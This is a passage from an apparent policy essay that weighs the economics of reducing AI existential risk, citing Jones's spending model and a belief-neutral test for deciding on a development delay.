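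Another reply is that a confident party should accept much stronger measures than it usually does. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones then accounts for the fact that spending may not reduce the risk much. With a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could in principle remove, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP a year. When he varied the risk between 0% and 2% along with the other assumptions, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in most cases, even when he gave future generations no weight.

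In the delay example, Jones's argument implies that 100 is too low an estimate of the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss were 1,000 and the loss from delay were still 3, the delay would break even at a risk of 0.6% and pass the belief-neutral test. The parties may therefore get further by discussing how bad a catastrophe would be than by arguing about its probability. A higher estimate of the loss will not persuade someone who puts the risk at one in a million or thinks the proposed measures would not work. Even in Jones's own model, the best choice is to spend nothing in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

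The belief-neutral test also favors whatever policy is already in place. When it cannot rank a change, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. For AI, that means letting development continue. But if a delay were already in force, the test could not justify lifting it either, because lifting it would gain 2.5 if the risk is 1% but lose 7 if the risk is 20%. The cautious party therefore has a reason to get a temporary delay adopted early, and the confident party has a reason to resist even a short one. An expiry date would make the delay easier to accept, since those who wanted to extend it would have to make their case again with the evidence available by then.
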